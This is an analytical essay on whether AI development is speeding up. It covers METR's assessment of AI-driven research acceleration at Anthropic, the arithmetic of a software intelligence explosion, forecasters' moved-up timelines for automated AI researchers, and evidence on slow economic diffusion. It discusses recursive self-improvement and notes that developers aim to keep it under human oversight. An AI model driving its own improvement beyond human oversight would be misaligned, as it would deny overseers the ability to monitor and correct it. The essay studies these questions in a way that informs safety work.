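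Todd expected Mythos Preview to complete six-hour tasks 80 percent of the time, based on its score on Anthropic's index. That would have been six months of progress in two months. In May, METR added only an early version of the model to its chart, so the result could not show how the finished model would perform. Naam's later comparison also makes the indicator less useful, since a model might complete six-hour tasks in METR's tidy tests but only much shorter ones in a company's daily work.

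The next releases gave clearer evidence. Fable 5 was on the trend line that the record had followed since September 2024. On Anthropic's own index, which Todd considered more relevant because it probably includes more programming, the next model kept Mythos Preview's lead but added little to it. Todd had thought Mythos Preview's result was most likely a fluke or due to an unusually large increase in training compute, and noted that the model cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor. The later scores are consistent with an increase in model size that Anthropic did not immediately repeat.

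Todd liked revenue as a measure because it is hard to fake. The combined revenue of the leading companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. But the total can accelerate even if no company does. Suppose one company has revenue of 90 and grows 3.5-fold a year, and another has 10 and grows tenfold. Their combined revenue grows 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third, because the faster company makes up more of the total each year. Todd therefore wanted to see whether Anthropic would keep growing tenfold a year after overtaking OpenAI. Anthropic's stock market launch later in the year went very well, but a high share price reflects what investors expect and doesn't show whether revenue kept growing at that rate.

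Computing prices are harder to interpret. The cost of renting computing power had usually fallen by about 30 percent a year. Todd reasoned that if AI could do a remote worker's job, companies would bid up the rent of a leading chip from around $2 an hour towards a typical office wage of about $50. If rents rose 30 percent every four months, that would take about four years. But prices could also rise because a single coding product became popular or factories could not make enough chips, so even a long rise would be weak evidence that AI was improving faster.

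Uplift is the indicator with the most new evidence. Anthropic's staff had guessed that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, but Todd preferred an estimate of 1.6 times, which would make overall progress only about 1.2 times as fast. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gave a much better informed estimate. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR's main result was that capabilities were advancing roughly twice as fast as before October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times.

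### What a change of slope leaves open

The date and size of a trend break can help narrow down its cause but rarely identify it. Within a few months in 2024, companies expanded reinforcement learning, trained models to reason in steps and let them use more computing power on each question. Epoch AI cannot separate their effects.

Whether the faster pace will last depends on which of these mattered. *METR Time Horizons* argues that reinforcement learning sped up progress because companies had been doing so little of it that they could scale it up tenfold without adding much to the total cost of training. Once it takes up a large share of the budget, it can't keep growing so much faster than everything else. The post predicts that the horizon will go back to doubling every seven months by 2027. Two years of doubling every three and a half months would still leave horizons about ten times as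 long as the old trend predicted. If progress then returned to the old rate, horizons would stay two years ahead of that trend.

Combining companies into one record can also hide the cause of a change in pace. In late 2026 the LessWrong user nostalgebraist pointed out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running thread, that the 2024 break in the index came from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models showed no break that year; theirs, about as large, came in late 2025. Each company seems to have roughly doubled its pace once, but the industry's combined record does not show two doublings.

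Epoch AI's score for Anthropic's best model rose from 149.6 in November 2025 to 161.0 in June 2026, a rate of about 21 points a year. The highest score from any company rose at only about 14 points a year over the same months. Anthropic's score rose faster because it began about four points behind Google's and caught up. The doubling that METR found at Anthropic is therefore compatible with an unchanged pace across the industry.

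Many people credit Anthropic's speed-up to AI coding agents, which by late 2025 were good enough to help with research. nostalgebraist thinks Anthropic could instead have sped up by adopting large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, a year after OpenAI did so in 2024. Nobody credited coding agents for OpenAI's speed-up, since the agents of 2024 weren't good enough. This is a reasonable challenge, but Anthropic already had a reasoning model in early 2025, so for nostalgebraist to be right, the delay must have been in the scale of the training. Anthropic could settle that with its records of how much computing power it used for reinforcement learning each month.

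## Whether AI is now speeding up its own development

A better training method, a round of hiring or a new supply of chips could each double a company's pace once, and the company could then keep to the new pace for years. Self-improvement leads to a takeoff only if faster progress produces AI that is better at AI research, which then speeds up progress further. So whether Anthropic's recent speed-up points to a takeoff depends more on its cause than on its size.

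### When feedback becomes an explosion

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, consider whether better software alone, without extra chips, could drive a runaway loop. That depends on the returns to software research, usually written *r*, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort so far doubles.

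Suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. When software efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so research goes twice as fast. But the easiest ideas have gone, and the next doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much research as the last one. At double speed, it therefore takes 2^(1/*r*) ÷ 2 times as long. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the next three go like this:

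| *r* | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 months | 24 months | 48 months | 96 months |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 2 | 12 months | 8.5 months | 6 months | 4.2 months |

An explosion needs *r* to be above 1, meaning that each doubling of research effort more than doubles the efficiency of the software. When *r* is 2, software efficiency takes less and less time to double, as in hyperbolic growth, and the formula gives no finite value after about 41 months. When *r* is 0.5, progress keeps slowing down even though AI does all of its own research.

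Limited computing power makes this harder to achieve. AI researchers need chips to run experiments, so doubling the number of researchers without adding chips won't double their output. If labour and experiments matter equally, doubling labour alone multiplies research effort by only about 1.4. For research to go twice as fast, the better software would have to supply four times as much labour, by making AI researchers more capable as well as more numerous.

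*Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) describes the loop through which AI could speed up its own development in three stages. More capable AI supplies more research labour, more labour raises total research effort, and more effort produces more capable AI. The effects of the stages multiply, so a strong effect at one stage can make up for a weak effect at another.

Real companies also keep buying chips. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal opinion, notes that computing power is tripling every year and estimates that this alone raises effective research input about 1.6-fold a year. Todd also points out a feedback loop in which better models bring in revenue that pays for more computing power. Progress could therefore speed up for years even if *r* is below 1, as long as the supply of chips keeps growing quickly.

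### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best evidence on whether such a loop is running comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the main figures. From 12 August to 29 October, a small METR team worked inside the company, with a combined workload equal to about two or three full-time employees. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use.

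The main measure of progress was Anthropic's version of the capabilities index. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's overall estimate, a rough doubling with a range of 1.3 to 3, applies to well-specified tasks.

Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that the gap might be because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, making the later rise look steeper than it was, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

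METR guessed that AI accounts for most of the current speed-up, perhaps 80 percent. It thought other factors had probably contributed when progress first sped up in late 2025, but was confident that faster growth in training compute was not one of them. Without human help, AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training a model, though researchers reported "signs of life". *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

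Outsiders can't check most of this, because Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not public. METR writes that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other AI developers. The redactions include estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

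Bot Mutiny also reports that, before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and capabilities. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR took no payment, but it acknowledged that criticising the redactions could affect its future access to companies. The 80 percent figure is more like expert testimony than an experiment readers can inspect.

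Anthropic's statements had been somewhat more cautious. In a public report in August, the company described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

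The factor of two matters because it is a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. To meet it, progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI must plausibly be the cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that its July models posed little catastrophic risk, but concludes that they may already have crossed its early warning threshold.

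#### A jump, a steeper slope, or both

Anthropic's public releases had suggested a single jump rather than a sustained speedup. Claude Mythos Preview jumped ahead of the trend, and the next model of its class then gained about as much as the earlier trend predicted. Mowshowitz agrees that the public models alone could fit a single jump, but he argues that the unreleased models in METR's data rule this out because they kept improving faster than the old rate.

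LessWrong user dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart to see how much depended on the choice of line, and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before also fits quite well. On this view, Anthropic's progress ran at about 1.5 times the old rate for much of 2026 and reached twice the old rate only recently. Part of the rise would then be a jump that might not recur, so extrapolating from the whole year's average would overestimate progress in 2027, unless the slope keeps getting steeper, as dprkay suspects it will.

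### From doubled progress to tenfold uplift

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) argues that to double progress, AI must be making Anthropic's researchers about ten times as fast. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence. Her calculation has four steps, each with its own assumption.

1. Capability depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the software. Training compute has not sped up, so software must account for the whole change. If software and compute had each supplied half of past progress, software would have to improve three times as fast for the total to double. If software had supplied two-thirds, it would have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3, because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.
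2. Software research needs both labour and experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally and that computing power for experiments has not grown faster than before. Labour then has to rise by the square of the speed-up in software, which is 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. In the past, steady growth in staff and computing power made up for this, but Anthropic can't hire people much faster than before. Cotra assumes that the uplift from AI has to keep growing just to hold progress at the doubled pace.
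4. After several months at that pace, the uplift needed today is above the 4 to 9 that was enough at the start. Cotra suggests about 10, and says that substantially more or less is plausible.

This uplift is in researchers' speed rather than their number. Ten people rarely get ten times as much done as one, so Cotra asks readers to imagine every researcher living through ten days for each day that passes outside. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* uses a similar definition, and in the spring it called even a fourfold uplift from Mythos Preview very unlikely.

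Cotra's reasoning is sound if its assumptions hold, but squaring magnifies any error in the starting figure. The table uses METR's central estimate, the ends of its range and an intermediate value, and assumes that software accounted for half of past progress. It leaves out the allowance for ideas becoming harder to find.

| Overall speed-up from AI | Speed-up in software | Uplift in labour |
|---|---|---|
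| 1.3 times | 1.6 times | 2.6 times |
| 1.7 times | 2.4 times | 5.8 times |
| 2 times | 3 times | 9 times |
| 3 times | 5 times | 25 times |

So METR's range of 1.3 to 3 is consistent with an uplift of about 2.6 to 25. The squaring step is less of a problem. Kwa cites an estimate by Ryan Greenblatt that gives labour slightly more weight than experiments. Under that estimate, doubling the speed of research requires an uplift of 3.5 instead of 4, and tripling it requires about 7.4 instead of 9.

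#### Estimates from the researchers' side

Two kinds of evidence measure uplift without starting from the capabilities index. Cotra reports that Anthropic's staff say internal models now make them about 12 times as productive. In the company's March 2026 survey, the median answer was 4 times. But people are bad at judging how much AI speeds them up. In a 2025 METR experiment, programmers believed that AI had made them about 20 percent faster when it had actually made them about 20 percent slower. Inexperience with the tools explains some of that error, but Anthropic's staff have experience with them.

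The other estimate is based on how much code Anthropic's contributors merge. In the second quarter of 2026, each merged eight times as much code a day as in 2021 to 2024. Anthropic calls this increase "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". Kwa assumed that coding used to take half of a researcher's time and that AI did not help with the rest. Under those assumptions, research output in a standard economic model rises by a factor of the square root of eight, or 2.83.

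The estimate stays close to 2.8 across a wide range of assumptions about how coding and other work fit together. These assumptions fall between two extremes that don't match what researchers do. If other work were a strict bottleneck, researchers would have no use for eight times as much code, and could at most have doubled their output of it. If extra code could easily replace other work, they would be spending nearly all their time on coding.

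But the extra code may be worth less than the old code. AI may write more lines to do the same job, and people may ask it for programs they would never have bothered to write by hand. If AI code is 1.83 times as wordy, which Kwa calls a sketchy estimate, the uplift drops to about 2. Kwa's central estimate was about 2.5, and he thought AI might double the overall speed of research "in the next year or so".

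METR's report came four months later. Going from 2.5 in the spring to 10 in the autumn would mean that uplift had quadrupled in about half a year. Some of the gap exists because Kwa counted only code, and the models had also improved. Even so, the spring estimate makes an uplift of around 5 more believable than 10, and 5 would still explain most of METR's result.

### The AI Futures Project's revised dates

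Five days after METR's report, the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts much earlier. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI alone was making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast, which is roughly 1 plus 80 percent of the extra 0.9. By that calculation, the world was five months ahead of *AI 2027*, the group's scenario of a very rapid takeoff.

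Their own forecasting model had made this look very unlikely. Less than three months earlier, they had run it with the assumptions of Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress in the group, and it still gave less than a 4 percent chance of a speed-up of at least 1.7 times by November 2026. Kokotajlo had given even odds that a "Superhuman AI Researcher", the group's term for AI able to replace a company's human researchers, would arrive before 2029. All the forecasters now think it will probably arrive during 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task by the end of 2027.

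They reached the new dates by several methods:

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift for each point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
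| A simple model by Davidson, assuming a software explosion | During 2027 |
| The group's own model, keeping only runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

The extrapolations of research judgement, reported uplift and automated tasks give dates within two years, even though they don't assume that automation will speed progress up further. This is the most persuasive part of the revision. A steeper trend brings the milestone closer even without a compounding feedback loop. But the methods share much of their evidence, so if METR's estimate is too high, or Anthropic's staff overrate their own productivity, several of the dates will shift together.

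The February 2027 date deserves the least weight. It relies on the fewer than 4 percent of the model's runs that match what happened, and these are mainly runs in which automation came early and strongly. If METR overestimated the speed-up, those are the wrong runs to keep. The date also moves later when the group requires the runs to match an estimated speed-up of 1.2 in May. Lifland and colleagues looked for what had been wrong with the model but reached no strong conclusion.

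Davidson thinks METR's report is strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, because AI is already better at this research, and improving faster, than he had realised. He thinks the report is only moderate evidence that progress will then accelerate to superintelligence.

Davidson's reasons follow the three stages of the loop. More capable AI has supplied much more research labour than he expected. That labour has also raised total research effort, although computing power grew no faster than before. This is evidence against the view of some economists that a shortage of experiments would prevent any large gain, but the shortage could still appear later. Researchers may also be able to see the value of some algorithms only in larger training runs, which need more chips. In the last stage, Davidson thinks each unit of effort has produced slightly more progress than expected. He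 concludes that the evidence "could go either way". Even without an explosion, he expects full automation to make progress two to three times as fast, which he thinks society can't handle.

### A speed-up that each company gets once

nostalgebraist's explanation, that OpenAI in 2024 and Anthropic in late 2025 each sped up once by adopting large-scale reinforcement learning, doesn't depend on METR's private data, since Anthropic's break is visible in Epoch AI's public index. If coding agents had begun to speed up research everywhere, OpenAI should have had another doubling on top of its first.

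This reading could also explain why METR's figure falls to 1.4 when it includes every developer. METR's comparison period runs from March 2024 to October 2025, so it already contains most of OpenAI's fast progress. The measured speed-up in later months would therefore be smaller for the industry than for Anthropic, which had not yet made the change during the comparison period.

In its report, METR acknowledges that causes other than AI probably helped start Anthropic's speed-up but says that AI is now the main reason it continues. For example, a new training method might give a company a year of quick gains, and by the time those ran out, AI tools might be good enough to keep up the pace. The chart would show a straight line throughout, even though the cause had changed.

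Its finding about training compute is a weaker reply, because Anthropic could have moved chips from pretraining to reinforcement learning while its total compute grew at the usual rate. Not all of Anthropic's researchers credited AI. According to dprkay, one favoured a different explanation, which the company redacted, and 2 of the 11 METR quoted put hiring among the biggest factors.

Davidson replies more generally that anyone who doubts that AI supplied the extra research labour needs another explanation for the faster progress. Perhaps each unit of research now achieves more, which would also strengthen the loop. But dprkay suspects that reinforcement learning already uses too much of the training compute for its share to double again, so if the gain came from reinforcement learning, it may not last.

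nostalgebraist probably has the better explanation of how Anthropic's speed-up began. METR is in a better position to judge what sustains it now, since its staff saw the intermediate measures and the researchers' own accounts. The disagreement would be much narrower if Anthropic had let METR publish its reasons for the 80 percent figure.

### Weak feedback and research judgement

In September 2026, before METR's report, Naam argued that the loop was real but 5 to 10 times too weak to sustain itself. He put the strength of the whole loop at about 0.1 to 0.2, where 1 is the level needed to keep progress from slowing. If he is right, AI could double the speed of research without setting off an explosion, and people and new chips would still be driving most of each advance.

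METR's result doesn't refute this, because it measures the size of a speed-up, not the strength of the loop that might follow. But it does cast some doubt on his estimate. If AI supplies most of the current speed-up and its contribution is still growing quickly, the loop is probably stronger than it was when people wrote nearly all the code. Naam's estimate is also for a loop that still includes people, and the loop could strengthen considerably as AI takes over their work.

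His argument about measurement has better support. His comparison of METR's chart with OpenAI's and Google's data suggested that AI handles much shorter tasks in real work than in tests. METR's finding at Anthropic also concerns well-specified tasks, and METR says the link to broader ability is uncertain. If the index overstates progress in research skill, each round of AI helping to develop better AI adds less than it appears to.

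In the forecaster Bodkin's model, the difficulty of checking research judgement delays the result to 2029. Training AI on research choices is slow because nobody can quickly tell whether a researcher was right to spend three months on one idea instead of another, whereas a computer can check whether a program runs.

Suppose judgement takes up 20 percent of a researcher's time and AI gives no help with it. Even if AI did everything else instantly, the researcher would work only five times as fast. For a tenfold speedup, the part AI can't help with would have to take up less than 10 percent of the researcher's time. Anthropic said in April that its acceleration was concentrated in "engineering execution rather than research judgment", as Kwa notes, and METR found in the autumn that AI still couldn't do the most important parts alone.

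The reply is that judgement doesn't have to remain a human task. AI might propose and run so many small experiments that researchers need less judgement, or it might learn judgement from the results. Lifland and colleagues track this skill directly and call it "research taste". In the typical run that matches METR's figures, AI already has the taste of a median researcher. That level is an output of their model rather than a test result from a laboratory, so it can't settle the dispute with Bodkin. The difference between 2027 and 2029 depends largely on how soon AI can be trusted to choose which expensive training runs a company should pay for.

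### Data that could separate the two explanations

Anthropic's scores over the next year will help show whether the speed-up has lasted, is growing or has ended. By dprkay's reading of METR's chart, the scores now rise by about 29 points a year. If the speed-up happened once and lasts, they should rise another 29 points over the next year. If the rate doubles over the year, they should rise about 42. The two predictions would be only about 3 points apart after six months, less than the uncertainty in a single score, but 13 points apart after a year. A return to around 14 points a year would suggest that the speed-up has ended.

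The index may be poorly suited to this purpose. Scores on Anthropic's benchmarks are nearing their maximum, and researchers keep writing new benchmarks to suit the latest models, which could make an accelerating trend look straight. Companies may also slow down on purpose. Kaplan writes that they must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight, and OpenAI has proposed common limits that developers would cross only once they could monitor their models well enough. If companies do slow down, a flatter line in 2027 would be weak evidence about whether AI is speeding up its own development.

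The timing of each improvement would be more informative. If AI is compounding its own progress, each stronger internal model should speed up research some months later, once staff have learned to use it and trained a successor. A one-time change in training should not produce this pattern. Other companies' results are also relevant. OpenAI adopted large-scale reinforcement learning in 2024, so a second lasting rise in its index scores, soon after its agents became useful for research, would be hard for nostalgebraist to explain.

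Better measurements of uplift would test Cotra's account. If ideas are getting harder to find, uplift has to keep rising for progress to stay at double the old rate. If uplift stopped rising at 5 and progress remained doubled for another year, either AI was not the main cause of the doubling or good ideas are more plentiful than Cotra assumes. Randomized trials, in which some researchers work without AI, would be more reliable than surveys, but METR found programmers so unwilling to give up AI that it couldn't run one.

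The most direct test would measure *r*. Every few months, a company could train a small model with the same amount of computing power, record how much better it was than the last one, and compare the gain with the labour and experiments behind it. If equal gains began to arrive sooner while computing power for research stayed fixed, the loop would be sustaining itself. METR has seen Anthropic's estimates of its own algorithmic progress, which Anthropic could publish once they are too old to help its rivals.

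## Gradual diffusion: how fast capabilities change work and the economy

People who favour the diffusion reading think AI's abilities may grow very quickly, but that its effects depend on how fast firms reorganise, legislators change laws, builders install equipment and people change their habits. They are therefore not surprised that American output per hour rose by only 2.1 percent in the year when, by METR's estimate, Anthropic's models began improving about twice as fast as before. Their view can be true whether or not a capability takeoff has begun, because it is about AI's effects.

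### Four stages between a model and a changed economy

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case for this reading in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" technologies can have very large effects. They predict that AI will transform the economy and society over decades, reject "fast takeoff" scenarios, and consider the usual conception of superintelligence incoherent. They present this view as the median outcome and don't give probabilities.

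They divide progress into stages, which Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* lists as invention, innovation, adoption and diffusion. The table applies these stages to legal work, extending an example from the review site Jotwell. The measures in the last column come from slides by Narayanan.

| Stage | Example | How researchers measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | A developer trains a better language model | Benchmarks |
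| Innovation | A software company builds a legal research tool on it | Studies of uplift |
| Adoption | Lawyers start using the tool | Surveys |
| Diffusion | Law firms change how they staff and price cases | Economic statistics |

Narayanan and Kapoor use "diffusion" here for the reorganisation that follows adoption, whereas most writers use it for the whole spread of a technology.

Each stage has its own delay. Casetext spent more than six months building its legal product on GPT-4 before the model was public. Lawyers then had to decide whether to use it. Narayanan told O'Reilly that the speed of adoption depends on how fast people change their behaviour and how soon companies outside the AI industry find new business models. Neither depends much on how fast models improve.

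The last delay is usually the longest. Narayanan's example is the electrification of factories. At first, many owners replaced the steam engine with one big electric motor and kept the old shafts and belts. The large gains came decades later, when firms gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory floor around the flow of work.

Narayanan also argues that slow adoption can hold back invention. Developers have already used most of the text on the internet, he says, so AI now has to learn by doing, and it can only do that where people let it work. Self-driving cars took decades partly for this reason. The argument is convincing for driving or running a hospital, where practice requires real roads or patients. It is weaker for mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. The results of autumn 2026 depended little on practice with customers.

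In November 2026, when models were much stronger, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan restated the position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and take recursive self-improvement seriously enough to test for it. Their first tests suggest that AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research, since expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers the agents wrote. They still think the speed at which people and organisations change will determine how quickly AI has its effects, although none of their four main theses repeats the forecast of "decades".

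Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as an example. AI may speed up the discovery of drugs, but clinical trials take years because of safety risks and regulation. They ask whether drug testing itself could become faster, for instance by replacing some of it with computer simulation. Many people don't consider this question, either because they expect superintelligence to remove the delay or because they regard it as permanent. On this view, the length of the delay is partly a choice, so a forecast of slow diffusion shouldn't treat today's delays as fixed.

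### How many businesses use AI

Estimates of the share of American firms using AI at the end of 2025 range from 18 to 78 percent. A Federal Reserve note (2026) compares several of them. The 32 percent figure in the table comes from *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a working paper based on the Census Bureau's survey of businesses.

| Survey | What the percentage refers to | Percent |
|---|---|---|
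| Census Bureau | Firms using AI, each counted equally | 18 |
| Census Bureau | Firms using AI, weighted by employees | 32 |
| Survey of Business Uncertainty | Firms using AI, weighted by employees | 78 |
| Survey of Business Uncertainty | Firms using generative AI, weighted by employees | 54 |
| Real-Time Population Survey | People in the labour force using generative AI | 41 |

Some of the gap comes from weighting. According to TechInformed, firms with at least 250 employees are 0.9 percent of American firms but have 56.2 percent of the employees, and large firms are more likely to use AI. The economist John Haltiwanger told the Richmond Fed (2026) that the nearly 80 percent figure, from a survey of about 1,000 firms, had contributed to a sense that AI was arriving very rapidly, although few people noticed the weighting.

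But weighting can't explain most of the 60-point gap, because weighting the Census Bureau's figures by employees too raises them by only 14 points. The rest presumably reflects who answered and what they counted as using AI. The Census Bureau asks whether the business used AI in the previous two weeks, which is a fairly demanding test.

A single survey repeated over time is more useful for judging speed than a comparison between surveys. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that the Census figure rose from 3.7 percent in September 2023 to about 10 percent in late 2025. It then jumped to about 18 percent because the Bureau changed the question. Until November 2025 it asked about AI use "in producing goods or services", and since then it has asked about use in any business function, so figures from before and after the change are not directly comparable.

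Under the new question, the share of firms using AI rose from 17.3 percent in mid-November 2025 to 24.6 percent in early October 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. Digital Watch's *US Census Bureau reports higher AI adoption among larger firms* puts the share at 19.8 percent in early May. The share therefore grew by a little under half a percentage point a month until May and by almost a full point a month afterwards.

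The pace roughly doubled, which may be a trend break. But this rests on three readings from a survey with some random error, and firms had predicted much of the growth. At the turn of the year, they expected 22 percent of businesses to be using AI within six months. If the rise after May was steady, AI use reached that level in mid-July, about when they had expected.

Small firms seem to account for part of the change. Up to May, the Bureau found no significant growth in AI use among firms with fewer than 20 employees, and fewer than 20 percent of those with one to four employees used AI. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) reports that the smallest firms had reached 23.3 percent by October, averaged over six surveys. AI use among firms with 250 or more employees rose from about 30 percent in February to 40.7 percent.

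Later results may be harder to compare with earlier ones because the survey's wording has changed. On 19 October the Bureau began asking firms about "Super Intelligence or SI", the new official name for AI under an executive order. The form includes a note that this used to be called artificial intelligence, but firms that use only a chatbot for simple tasks may still hesitate to report that they use superintelligence.

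Payment records show wider use. The FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses were paying for an AI product or service in September 2026. That figure comes from Ramp, a corporate card provider whose customers probably buy new software sooner than the average firm. In Ramp's data, adoption jumped after ChatGPT launched in late 2022 and has risen steadily since, with no sign of a second jump in 2026.

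Most firms that use AI use it in only a few business functions. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) describes the Bureau's latest supplement, which covers 15 functions, including finance, marketing and customer service. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* finds that 57 percent of firms with AI use it in three functions or fewer.

### Hours, jobs and productivity

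The share of workers who use generative AI has barely changed since the autumn of 2025. The Real-Time Population Survey put it at 41 percent of the labour force that November. In August 2026 Harvard University's tracker, which draws on the same series of surveys, put it at 40.5 percent of employed people. Early adoption was about three times as fast as that of personal computers at work, but it slowed during nine months in which the models improved a great deal, as people who think habits set the pace would expect.

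Those workers use generative AI in 5.3 percent of all work hours and report that it saves 2.1 percent of all work hours, or roughly 24 minutes per hour of use. An early estimate cited in Narayanan's slides put use at 0.5 to 3.5 percent of hours. AI has therefore become a larger part of working life, though two estimates are too few to show a trend.

A time saving of 2.1 percent would be noticeable in national statistics if workers spent all the saved time on more work. Spread over the almost four years since ChatGPT appeared, it would add a little more than half a percentage point a year to productivity growth. But people judge their own time savings badly, as METR found with programmers, and they may spend the saved time on something else. Work finished early may also have to wait for someone else, such as a manager who needs to read a report.

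Employers have noticed much less. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero et al., 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Although 69 percent of their firms used AI, nine in ten executives said it had not affected their firm's employment or productivity over the previous three years. The executives themselves used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week.

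The executives expect more from the next three years, with AI raising productivity by 1.4 percent, raising output by 0.8 percent and cutting employment by 0.7 percent. Employees at similar firms expect AI to raise employment by 0.5 percent. The executives' forecast amounts to less than half a point of extra productivity growth a year. This fits the most sceptical view of takeoff, since Cotra describes some people who think AGI is near but expect it only to sustain growth of about 2 percent a year or add half a point to it.

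The Census Bureau has asked American firms twice how AI has affected their total number of employees. In the winter of 2023 to 2024, 2.8 percent said AI had increased the number and 2.6 percent said it had reduced it. Two years later, 2.3 percent reported an increase, 2.0 percent a decrease, and 95.7 percent no change. Tabarrok concludes, "so far, so good". The figures show no departure from trend, even though far more firms were using AI by the second survey. But they count firms, not jobs, so a bank that dismissed 10,000 people would count the same as a café that dismissed one.

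American productivity looks ordinary too. Output per hour outside farming rose 2.1 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. That is close to the average since the late 1940s. Headlines gave a higher number, such as the 3.6 percent in Times of Oman's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026), because they reported the latest quarter's growth at an annual rate. Together, the two figures imply that productivity grew at an annual rate of only about 1.6 percent over the previous three quarters. One strong quarter is common in this series, and the Bureau will revise these first estimates.

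In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, written for the Federal Reserve, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) examined the wider American evidence, mostly in June. They found that AI had small and mixed effects on employment and small effects on productivity. Productivity growth had picked up in recent years, but they think the causes probably predate the spread of generative AI.

Investment is the clear exception. Carollo and colleagues report that spending on data centres has risen sharply, that memory chips have become more expensive, and that the companies producing AI models now account for a noticeable part of the software industry's output. Five technology companies spent $412 billion on capital investment in 2025, which TechInformed puts at 1.31 percent of American GDP. This is a real departure from trend, but it measures spending to build AI, which would look the same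 whether or not the AI turned out to be useful.

Much of this evidence is also old by the standards of the technology. The second set of Census answers on employment runs only to February 2026, and the executives' survey came out the same month. The public got its first Mythos-class model in June, so the surveys mostly record the effects of earlier, weaker models.

### Britain's inventions and Rostow's "take-off"

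Economists were using the word "take-off" long before anyone applied it to AI. Walt Rostow used it in *The Stages of Economic Growth* (1960) for a period of two or three decades in which an economy begins to grow steadily, as investment rises from about 5 percent of national income to more than 10 percent. He dated Britain's take-off to the years from 1783 to 1802.

The dates seemed right because a cluster of inventions had just appeared. James Hargreaves built the spinning jenny in about 1764. In 1769 Richard Arkwright patented the water frame and James Watt patented a much more efficient steam engine. Samuel Crompton's spinning mule followed in 1779, Henry Cort's method of making wrought iron in 1784 and Edmund Cartwright's power loom in 1785.

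Early estimates of national output supported Rostow. In 1962 Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole calculated that British output grew by about 2.1 percent a year from 1780 to 1801 and about 3.1 percent a year from 1801 to 1831. Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley later reduced these figures to roughly 1.3 and 2 percent. The population was growing quickly too, so output per person rose by less than half a percent a year during Rostow's take-off. At 0.4 percent a year, output per person would take about 170 years to double.

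The earlier estimates had given too much weight to cotton, which was growing very fast but was still a small industry. For example, if one industry makes up 2 percent of an economy and grows by 10 percent a year while everything else grows by 0.7 percent, the whole economy grows by about 0.9 percent a year. After twenty years at these rates, the industry makes up about 11 percent of the economy, and total growth has nearly doubled to 1.7 percent a year.

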